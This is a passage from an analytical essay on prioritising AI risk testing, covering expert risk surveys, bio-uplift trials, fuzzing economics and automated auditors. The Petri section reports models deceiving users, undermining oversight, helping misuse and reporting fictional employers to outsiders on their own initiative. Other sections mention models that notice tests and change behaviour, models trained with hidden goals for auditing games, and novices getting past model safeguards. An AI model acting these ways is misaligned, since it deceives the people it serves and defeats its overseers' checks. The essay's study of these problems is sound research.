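Borrowing an index from another field avoids the shortage of data but assumes that AI won't change the pattern of losses. This is doubtful because a human gang can attack only so many companies in a week, while AI agents could attack thousands on the same day. Losses that used to happen separately would then happen together. Defenders will also use AI, which could make extreme losses rarer again. We can't tell from the older data which effect will be larger.

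Autonomy threats have no record of past losses from which to estimate their severity. The Hugging Face breach was a real incident, but a few incidents with limited damage provide almost no information about how much damage the worst could do. Estimates therefore depend on judgments about how the harm would happen, and people who disagree about that have no data to resolve their disagreement.

### What 272 experts estimated

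*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is one of the few attempts to compare AI risks with one another. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery, one of its authors, and colleagues had built from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks in their own areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

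The experts did this for two versions of the five years to late 2030. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95 percent interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
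| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Known threats rank highest, as supporters of concentration would expect, but the margin is small. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks overlaps heavily with the one for power centralization (control of AI passing to a few people or groups), which is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

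With mitigation, the lead disappears. Environmental harm is at 12 percent, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment are at 11 percent. None of the 24 risks is below 5 percent.

Mitigation reduced the chance of catastrophe by 8 to 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and misalignment (AI systems that act against human goals). These were the largest reductions, and a supporter of concentrating effort on known threats could cite them as a sign that such effort has a high marginal return. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because a risk that starts higher can fall by more percentage points. The proportional reductions were similar, at about 43 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 39 percent for power centralization.

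All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of the panel chose them. Power centralization followed at 23.5 percent, then disinformation and influence at 22.1 percent, with dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 percent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the panel did have preferences, but it was not close to a consensus that a few threats are much more worrying than the rest.

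Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th for severity but 8th as a concern. The difference may reflect worries that the severity scale couldn't capture, or simply news coverage of the harm.

### How far to trust the percentages

The figures are probably too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not ask for this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated, because one event could count toward several risks. Even so, few people who follow AI would put the chance of a million deaths or an equivalent disaster by 2030 close to 85 percent.

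Several features of the study could have inflated the numbers. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. They were rating subjects they had chosen to work on, and people tend to choose subjects they think are important. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

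Each risk had a different set of raters, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the ranking could be wrong if some experts exaggerated more than others. Specialists in power centralization and cyberattacks may both overrate the risks in their own field, and the study can't determine which group does so more.

The categories also fit the known threats badly. "Dangerous capabilities" covers weapons development and cyber offence, but also persuasion and political strategy. It overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", so an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" is more a cause of harm than a kind of harm, since a race between developers does damage by making other disasters more likely. Nobody can work out the share that belongs to biological, cyber and autonomy threats by adding up such figures.

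### A top level without a ceiling

Even perfectly accurate percentages would not determine the shares of expected harm, because the scale's top level, "catastrophic", has a minimum but no maximum. It includes both an attack that kills 1.1 million people and one that ends civilisation.

Suppose a weapons catastrophe kills 50 million people on average, and a power-centralization catastrophe kills 1.5 million. The expected deaths are

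0.21 × 50 million = 10.5 million

0.18 × 1.5 million = 270,000

and weapons are 39 times as harmful. If both kinds of catastrophe kill the same number on average, weapons are only 1.2 times as harmful. The panel's answers are equally compatible with both.

Power centralization could also carry more expected harm than weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If a power-centralization catastrophe were as bad as 100 million deaths and a weapons catastrophe killed 1.5 million people, power centralization would carry 57 times the expected harm of weapons.

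Expected harm also depends on the tail index. If death tolls above a million follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the average among them is 2 million. With an index of 1.1, it is 11 million. Two risks with identical entries in the table could therefore differ more than fivefold in expected harm, and the difference would be even larger if one of them had an index near or below 1.

The average severity scores are even less useful for this purpose. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Level 3 means up to 99 deaths and level 4 means up to a million, so a small difference in score can mean an enormous difference in deaths.

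The scale's thresholds for different kinds of harm don't match well either. A loss of $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths, although even at $1 million per life, a million deaths would be worth ten times as much. Slow economic harm can therefore reach the top level while doing much less damage than a pathogen would have to. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some existing harms already exceeded that every year.

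A panel could fix much of this by adding levels at 10 million, 100 million and a billion deaths, or by estimating the average size of a catastrophe as well as its probability. The other omission is harder to fix. The experts could rate only the 24 risks they were given, so although the list is much longer than any developer's, the study has no figure for harms that nobody thought to include. The 24th risk, harm to AI systems themselves, was on the list but didn't fit the severity scale, which didn't count harm to an AI. The experts therefore didn't know how to rate it, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

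### Forecasters give lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments have produced much smaller figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths, rather than a million.

The two sets of numbers may conflict less than they appear to. If the chance of more than a million deaths is 21.5 percent and the chance of more than 800 million is 0.35 percent, the tail index between those points is about 0.6. With the lower tournament estimate of 0.01 percent, the index is about 1.15. Both values are within the range researchers have found for epidemics. This agreement could be a coincidence, since many of the panel's catastrophes would be financial or political and kill far fewer people. But the size of the gap alone is no reason to dismiss either group.

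In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 percent if those models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were screened.

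At 1.5 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 7 percent. That is a third of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, which covers a broader range of threats but has a death threshold ten times higher.

This forecast supports concentration better than the Delphi study does, because it separates the danger AI adds from the danger that was already there and includes an estimate of how much safeguards would help. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk means 6,000 expected deaths a year if such an epidemic kills 500,000 people on average, and 240,000 if it kills 20 million, roughly the average Cirillo and Taleb estimated for large epidemics. Either figure would justify a serious effort. But the forecast can't be used to compare this threat with power centralization or emotional dependence on chatbots, because the specialists weren't asked about those.

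### Putting a price on the known threats

Researchers can estimate expected harm from its components instead of asking experts for an overall probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for cyber and biological threats, multiplying the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success.

For cyber, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. They assign phishing, for example, 80 million attempts, a 10 percent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads to 20 percent more phishing attempts, and that 12 percent of these extra attempts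 succeed, which would add $19.2 billion.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm if anyone can buy access to it. About 73 percent of this comes from cheap, common crimes such as phishing and email fraud against businesses. Attacks by the most sophisticated groups, on national infrastructure and heavily defended organisations, add about $0.25 billion. On these numbers, most of the expected harm from this known threat comes from frequent, moderate crime, to which a framework aimed at catastrophes would give the least attention.

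The result reflects assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues, who don't present it as a finding. They chose the figures for each kind of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion, and they call the dominance of cheap crime a modelling choice. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defence offset three-quarters of the harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

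Anterola and colleagues' assumptions about damage matter more for the dispute about concentration. The most expensive attack in their calculation costs $10 billion, the same as NotPetya, and they assume that AI does not make successful attacks more damaging. The calculation therefore excludes the $100 billion catastrophe that the argument for concentration is about. If the tail index for cyber losses is 0.6 or 0.7, the events they leave out could outweigh everything they include.

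Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not produce a number for biological threats. Their method divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. If the other stages together stop 9,999 attempts in 10,000, a model that raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50 percent to 100 percent raises the overall chance only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Attackers who have several ways to get a pathogen or release it have better odds, and Anterola and colleagues think AI is also eroding the practical barriers. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that no data can correct guesses about the number of attempts, the chance of success or the death toll.

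The threshold proposed for AI that automates its own development is based on speed rather than on an estimate of harm. A model meets it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend for three months. Such a model might make every other danger worse, but the threshold doesn't indicate by how much. Of the three known threats, one has a dollar figure, which rests heavily on its authors' assumptions, and the other two have no figure.

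### Whether the three threats dominate

The Delphi results at least show what someone must believe to hold that the known threats carry most of the expected harm. The three risks closest to these threats are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment (about 17 percent under business as usual). Their chances of catastrophe add up to about 60 percentage points. The other 21 risks add up to at least 197 points: about 47 for power centralization, competitive dynamics and false information together, at least 10 for each of 12 more, and at least 5 for each of the remaining 6. The categories in both groups overlap, so the comparison is rough.

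If catastrophes of every kind were equally bad, the known threats would account for less than a quarter of the expected harm. They would account for half only if the catastrophes they caused were, on average, at least three times as bad as the others. They would account for nine-tenths, roughly the share supporters of concentration have in mind, only if those catastrophes were at least thirty times as bad.

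That belief is defensible. A pathogen that killed 50 million people would be about thirty times as bad as a disaster that killed 1.5 million. Autonomy threats make the case stronger still for anyone who takes human extinction seriously. If 1 in 100 catastrophes from misaligned AI killed all 8 billion people, those cases alone would bring the average to 80 million deaths per catastrophe. Supporters of concentration can fairly say that few other items on the panel's list could kill on that scale.

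The argument then rests on the most extreme outcomes, where the evidence is weakest. Epidemics are real evidence that a biological catastrophe could be that large. Past cyber incidents provide some evidence that an attack could cause very large financial losses, but none that it could cause mass deaths. The claim that autonomy threats could be that severe is supported only by argument. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is comparable to the death of hundreds of millions would also reject the ranking, and that disagreement would be about values as much as facts.

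None of these comparisons includes harms that nobody has foreseen. The best-known separate estimate for those is by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 30 from unforeseen risks from human activity. His total for all risks was about 1 in 6, so the unforeseen ones make up about a fifth of the total.

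That is twice the share given to unlisted harm in the invented budget split, and it would be a serious argument for exploration if it estimated what AI developers' lists leave out. But Ord's unforeseen risks could come from any technology, and he counts the danger from unaligned AI separately. He also warns that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. By his figures, unaligned AI and engineered pandemics together are four times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as all unforeseen risks combined, which supports giving them most of the effort but not nearly all of it.

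## What deeper testing of known threats adds

Even if biological, cyber and autonomy threats account for most of the expected harm from AI, another test for them may prevent little of it. Developers already test for these threats and have put safeguards on many of their models as a precaution, so another test may change less than the first ones did.

### When a result can change a decision

The value of information is how much better people can expect to do by deciding after they see a result instead of before. A test has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision.

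Suppose safeguards against bioterrorism cost 1 unit, and a dangerous model released without them would do 20 units of harm. If safeguards prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent. Say the developer's estimate is 60 percent, and a trial would move it to either 40 or 80 percent with equal probability. The developer will want safeguards either way, so the trial has no value for this decision, however well the researchers run it.

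If safeguards cost more, the same trial can be worth running:

| Cost of safeguards | Worth having above | Best choice without the trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Safeguards | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | Safeguards | 1 |
| 12 | 60% | Either | 2 |
| 15 | 75% | No safeguards | 0.5 |
| 18 | 90% | No safeguards | 0 |

If safeguards cost 10 units, the developer would install them without the trial. With the trial, it would still install them if the estimate rose to 80 percent, but if the estimate fell to 40 percent it would do better to skip them and accept 8 units of expected harm. The average of 10 and 8 is 9, so the trial saves 1 unit. The saving is greatest when the developer was undecided before the trial.

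Even a trial that settled the question for certain would be worth little when safeguards are cheap. If safeguards cost 1 unit, the trial would let the developer skip them 40 percent of the time, saving 0.4 units on average.

Real safeguards take up engineers' time and also get in the way of legitimate users. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic sends most biology and chemistry requests made to its leading model, Fable, to the older Opus 4.8, which it considers safer in those fields. The more the weaker model hinders biologists' work, the more it is worth finding out whether the stronger one is really dangerous.

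### Acting before the tests are conclusive

Since 2025, developers have often acted without waiting for a clear result. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

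Developers explain such decisions in system cards, the testing reports published with a new model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

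For a developer in this position, one more trial of whether a model can help a novice is like the trial in the first row of the table. The developer will keep the safeguards unless the result is extremely reassuring, and few trials are good enough to be that reassuring. This is the best argument that more testing of known threats now adds little.

The argument is weaker for models close to a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials published since 2023 that measured AI help with weapons. In the trial that covered Opus 4, the reported uplift was 2.53 times for that model and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the stricter safeguards, so the company was still using evidence to distinguish between models.

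Treating a model as if it has crossed one threshold, as a precaution, also leaves open whether it has crossed the next. Under OpenAI's definition, reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out this rating for Astra. Weeks later, it gave Astra the rating and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, though good evidence could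 still change that judgment.

However, a test result can trigger a commitment only if the developer has made one. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, but Anterola and colleagues found that the company dropped the category from its February 2026 framework without ever setting a threshold. Anthropic still runs cyber tests and can act on the results, but it hasn't committed to act at any particular score.

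Once a developer has assumed that a model is dangerous, it usually learns more by testing the safeguards than by testing the model's capabilities. In the example, a 60 percent chance of 20 units of harm is 12 units of expected harm. If the safeguards actually stop only half of it, 6 units remain. If a test exposes this weakness and the developer improves the safeguards so that they stop 90 percent, only 1.2 units remain. The test would then have averted 4.8 units of expected harm, while the capability trial averted none.

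Such weaknesses may well be common. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Self-reports from novices don't show that the information would have helped a terrorist, but developers who rely on those safeguards should want to know how people got past them.

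### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest laboratory trial of a known threat took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus and tried to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

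The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

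The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though even this could plausibly have been chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

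After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The interval is good evidence against a fivefold effect from these models, but it is too wide for a developer who needs to rule out a doubling.

The trial was less informative than planned because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have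 a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

This supports the claim that spreading a budget thinly wastes it. Even a trial with 153 people over eight weeks was too small to settle the main question, and most other trials have been far smaller. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes two laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants, that produced no clear answer.

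The result of the Active Site trial surprised most specialists and skilled forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of current risk, according to an account by one of the trial's organisers published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial also showed how well beginners do without AI, which people had disagreed about. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A doubling could matter to a government deciding how strictly to screen orders for synthetic DNA, even if AI developers had already installed every safeguard they were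 willing to.

### How quickly the result goes out of date

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only partway through the trial. Developers have since replaced all of these models. How well the trial's result applies to newer models depends on why AI helped so little.

If beginners failed because laboratory work takes manual skill, better models might not help them much more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits that explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. But the models also frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. A later analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found frequent errors throughout the participants' conversations with the models. Newer models may well make fewer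 mistakes, so the trial gives less reassurance about them than it would if a lack of manual skill had been the only problem.

In the computer-based study that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They used several of the same models as the Active Site participants, including Opus 4 and o3, so newer models don't explain the larger effect. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that computer-based tests can greatly overstate how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

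The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described another desk test. Reflection, which developed Beam, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or its rival Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a working plan would need. Because the sample was small and included a large outlier, Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. Even that conclusion is too strong, because such a sample leaves the result uncertain and comparing the two models doesn't show how well the novices would have done with neither. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

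### Tests that models have outgrown

Question sets no longer give developers much reassurance, because models now score too well on them. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times. *ABC-Bench* (2026) presents harder tasks that combine biology with programming. Major developers use it, and leading models already match or exceed human experts on it.

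The next model will almost certainly score high on the same questions too, and because everyone expects this, developers will learn little from the result. A harder test could produce a high or low score, so they would learn more from it. A suite that has become useless can therefore be a sign that developers are testing at the wrong level of difficulty, even if they are spending the right amount of effort on known threats.

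METR's measurements of autonomy illustrate the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, only 5 take a human 16 hours or longer. If a model succeeds at half of all such tasks, an estimate of its success rate from five of them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 100 tasks of that length, and adding a thousand one-hour tasks would not reduce it.

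The UK AI Security Institute tests models' cyber capabilities on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. A frontier model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later saved version of the model did so in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18 percent of the time. More attempts would show whether the model had improved, but they aren't needed if the decision depends only on whether a model can complete such an attack at all, because the first success showed that one can.

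Anterola and colleagues caution that the range doesn't directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. Karnofsky proposes a test that would come closer to doing so, in which people with mid-level skills attack cooperating organisations with a model's help. That test would be harder to arrange, but its result would be more likely to change someone's mind.

Models that recognise a test also make its results less informative, because they may behave differently when they think the situation is real.

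### The cost of finding the next fault

Software testing provides the best data on how returns to testing diminish. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of new faults. If finding one additional fault takes twice as many machines, finding the next takes four times the original number. Finding the same faults sooner requires far fewer extra machines, since doubling the number of machines halves the time.

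This pattern arises because a few faults are easy to hit and a great many are very rare. A fuzzer finds the easy ones almost at once and then spends most of its time hitting them again. Böhme and Falk note that the pattern fails if all faults are equally easy to find, or if only one is left. They simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their data and assumed that machines share discoveries instantly, so in practice the computing power needed would rise even faster.

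This is the logarithmic curve that Cotton-Barratt proposed for problems of unknown difficulty, and here data support it. The curve doesn't imply that testers should stop early. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of running a fuzzer and fixing what it finds with the cost of responding to the faults that people miss without it. Suppose testing starts at 1 unit of effort and each doubling finds one more fault. If each missed fault would do 100 units of damage, doubling the effort is worthwhile seven times. At 10,000 units of damage, it is worthwhile 14 times. Faults that are a hundred times as harmful therefore justify 128 times as much effort, even though that effort finds only twice as many of them. Supporters of concentration can fairly argue from this that catastrophic threats deserve testing well past the point where discoveries become rare.

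The fuzzing result applies best to AI when testers search for faults one after another, as they do when they try thousands of prompts to get past a safeguard. Testers should then find most of the easy ways through early on. An attacker with the same tools would also need increasing effort to find each new way through, provided the developer had fixed what the testers found.

The fuzzing result applies less well to trials like Active Site's, which estimate one quantity instead of collecting faults. The error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people. Unlike a fuzzer working on finished software, AI testers also return to near the start of the curve with each new model, when discoveries take little effort.

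Returns also fall much more slowly when testers use different methods. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses an exponent to describe how fast the rate of discovery falls, with a higher exponent meaning a faster fall. Simple fuzzers had exponents of 2 to 4, while participants in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report faults, had a collective exponent of about 0.4. Once a search has run ten times as long, discoveries come at a hundredth of the earlier rate if the exponent is 2, but at about 40 percent of it if the exponent is 0.4.

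A better testing method can also find more faults for less money. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tested Gondar, a system that uses language models to find risky operations in Java programs and work out how an attacker could exploit them. Gondar found more than three times as many faults as large-scale fuzzing, and cost $2,429 to $3,051 compared with $3,264 for the fuzzing. With a cheaper open-weight model, it still exploited 35 faults for $392. A developer whose usual safety tests no longer find anything should probably change the tests before deciding to spend the money elsewhere.

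### What a harder test costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is between the estimated costs of two biology question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Developers can reuse a question set on every new model, but models now pass most question sets within months. A trial with 350 people in each group would cost about $9 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but probably less because most of the cost is fixed.

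Staff are scarcer than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and according to METR, the main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can run a complicated study day to day. Harder questions will need even more of them. Researchers testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would have to recruit the experts, decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and keep the results secure.

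Testing in biology is also limited because researchers can't ethically test the whole path to a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Extra effort would probably give a clearer answer in cyber than in biology, even though the case for enormous harm is stronger in biology.

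Governments have begun to spend much more. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Either sum could pay for dozens of trials the size of Active Site's, if there were teams to run them. Those teams would need some of the same experienced people as a serious open-ended search.

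Time is also a constraint, because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the quick tests developers run on each model can be trusted. If a trial then found a serious danger, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only for models the developer still controls. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, so a trial that finishes six months later can influence only the next release.

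## What open-ended search finds

Large laboratory trials are slow because they need people who are hard to hire. Open-ended search has become much easier to start since 2025 because language models can now do a lot of the work. People still have to choose where the search begins and recognise the harms it finds. Those two jobs now account for much of the search's cost and many of the harms it misses.

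### Expert red teams

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts inside and outside a company explore a model without keeping to a list of risk categories. They would look for dangers the company missed when it worked out in advance how the model could do harm. Reviewers would sort the findings in several stages, looking harder at those that seem significant. For the serious ones, analysts would do risk modelling, writing out step by step how the harm could happen and estimating how likely it is. The company could then design tests around those steps.

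Their example is a model that can take in very long texts. A developer might have tested the model's biology knowledge from training and found it safe, but a user can now supply the missing knowledge in the conversation. This is a new route to a listed harm, and a good biology team might have found it without open-ended search.

Campos and colleagues point out that a company can do most of its work on risk before a model exists. Planned tests and the search for unforeseen dangers both require the model, so they compete for the same few weeks before release.

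Red-teaming isn't always open-ended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 7 percent for identifying unknown risks because its red team looked for speculative risks only within set categories, such as biased or disallowed outputs.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the best-known automated auditor, which anyone can download. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to test. In one, an AI financial adviser finds a memo with orders to push every client into risky investments, starting the next day, to raise fees. An auditor model then plays the client, invents the files and tools, and can rewind and try another approach if the tested model refuses. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user, and the researcher reads the most interesting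 transcripts.

In the pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds and five auditors, which produced 555 transcripts per model. The models sometimes deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with misuse. They also sometimes tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. Researchers read the transcripts of these attempts, formed four hypotheses about what triggered them, and tested each by changing the scenario. Models were much more likely to go to outsiders when they worked on their own than when they answered to a user.

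Anthropic says a test took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. The comparison slightly overstates the time Petri saves, since by then the researchers knew what the test should look like.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and tried to stop models from noticing that they were being tested. More realistic seeds and a filter for implausible auditor behaviour cut the rate at which Claude models showed they had noticed by a median of 47 percent. But some models then overlooked the planted opportunities to misbehave, because the researchers had hidden them among ordinary material. A low score for such a model is weak evidence of what it would do if it noticed the opportunity.

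Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, using a tool designed for breadth to target a specific autonomy threat. Whether a Petri run counts as open-ended search therefore depends mostly on the seeds.

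### Models that invent the tasks

A search can also begin with almost no human suggestions. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a "scientist" and another as its subject. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and writes a new task with a way to score it. It discards tasks that are too similar to old ones. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records what the subject consistently gets right or wrong.

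With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. Human reviewers judged 92 percent of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though less so on very difficult tasks. About a fifth of proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from finished. Like the Good-Turing estimate, that figure depends on the searcher. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and the same subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them in areas GPT-4o had not explored.

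The failures Lu and colleagues describe are mild. GPT-4o got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong, and Llama3-8B repeated itself endlessly while solving a logic puzzle. The method is also better suited to finding gaps in ability than to finding harms. It sorts results into successes and failures, but a dangerous capability would appear as a success, so someone would still have to notice that it was dangerous.

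### Grouping real conversations

Developers can also study how people use a model. *Clio* (2024) describes the Anthropic system that introduced this method. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as the user's task. Software groups similar conversations, another model summarises each group, and analysts browse the groups from broad subjects to narrow ones. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, so analysts can find unexpected uses that many people share.

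Rare harms are harder to see this way. To protect privacy, Clio removes small groups of conversations, for instance those with fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). If one conversation in a million involved some new harm, Anthropic would need to process about 50 million before the group was large enough to keep, even if Clio grouped every case together. The choice of which features to sort by also matters. Sorting by what users ask for may show that many of them discuss religion, but not that the model is encouraging some of them to believe they are prophets.

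### Looking for planted faults

To count what a search missed, someone has to know what was there. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed a blind auditing game for this purpose. One team trains a model with a known fault, in this case a hidden goal, and auditors who don't know the fault try to find it. Human research teams played the game first, but people can't play it again once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents.

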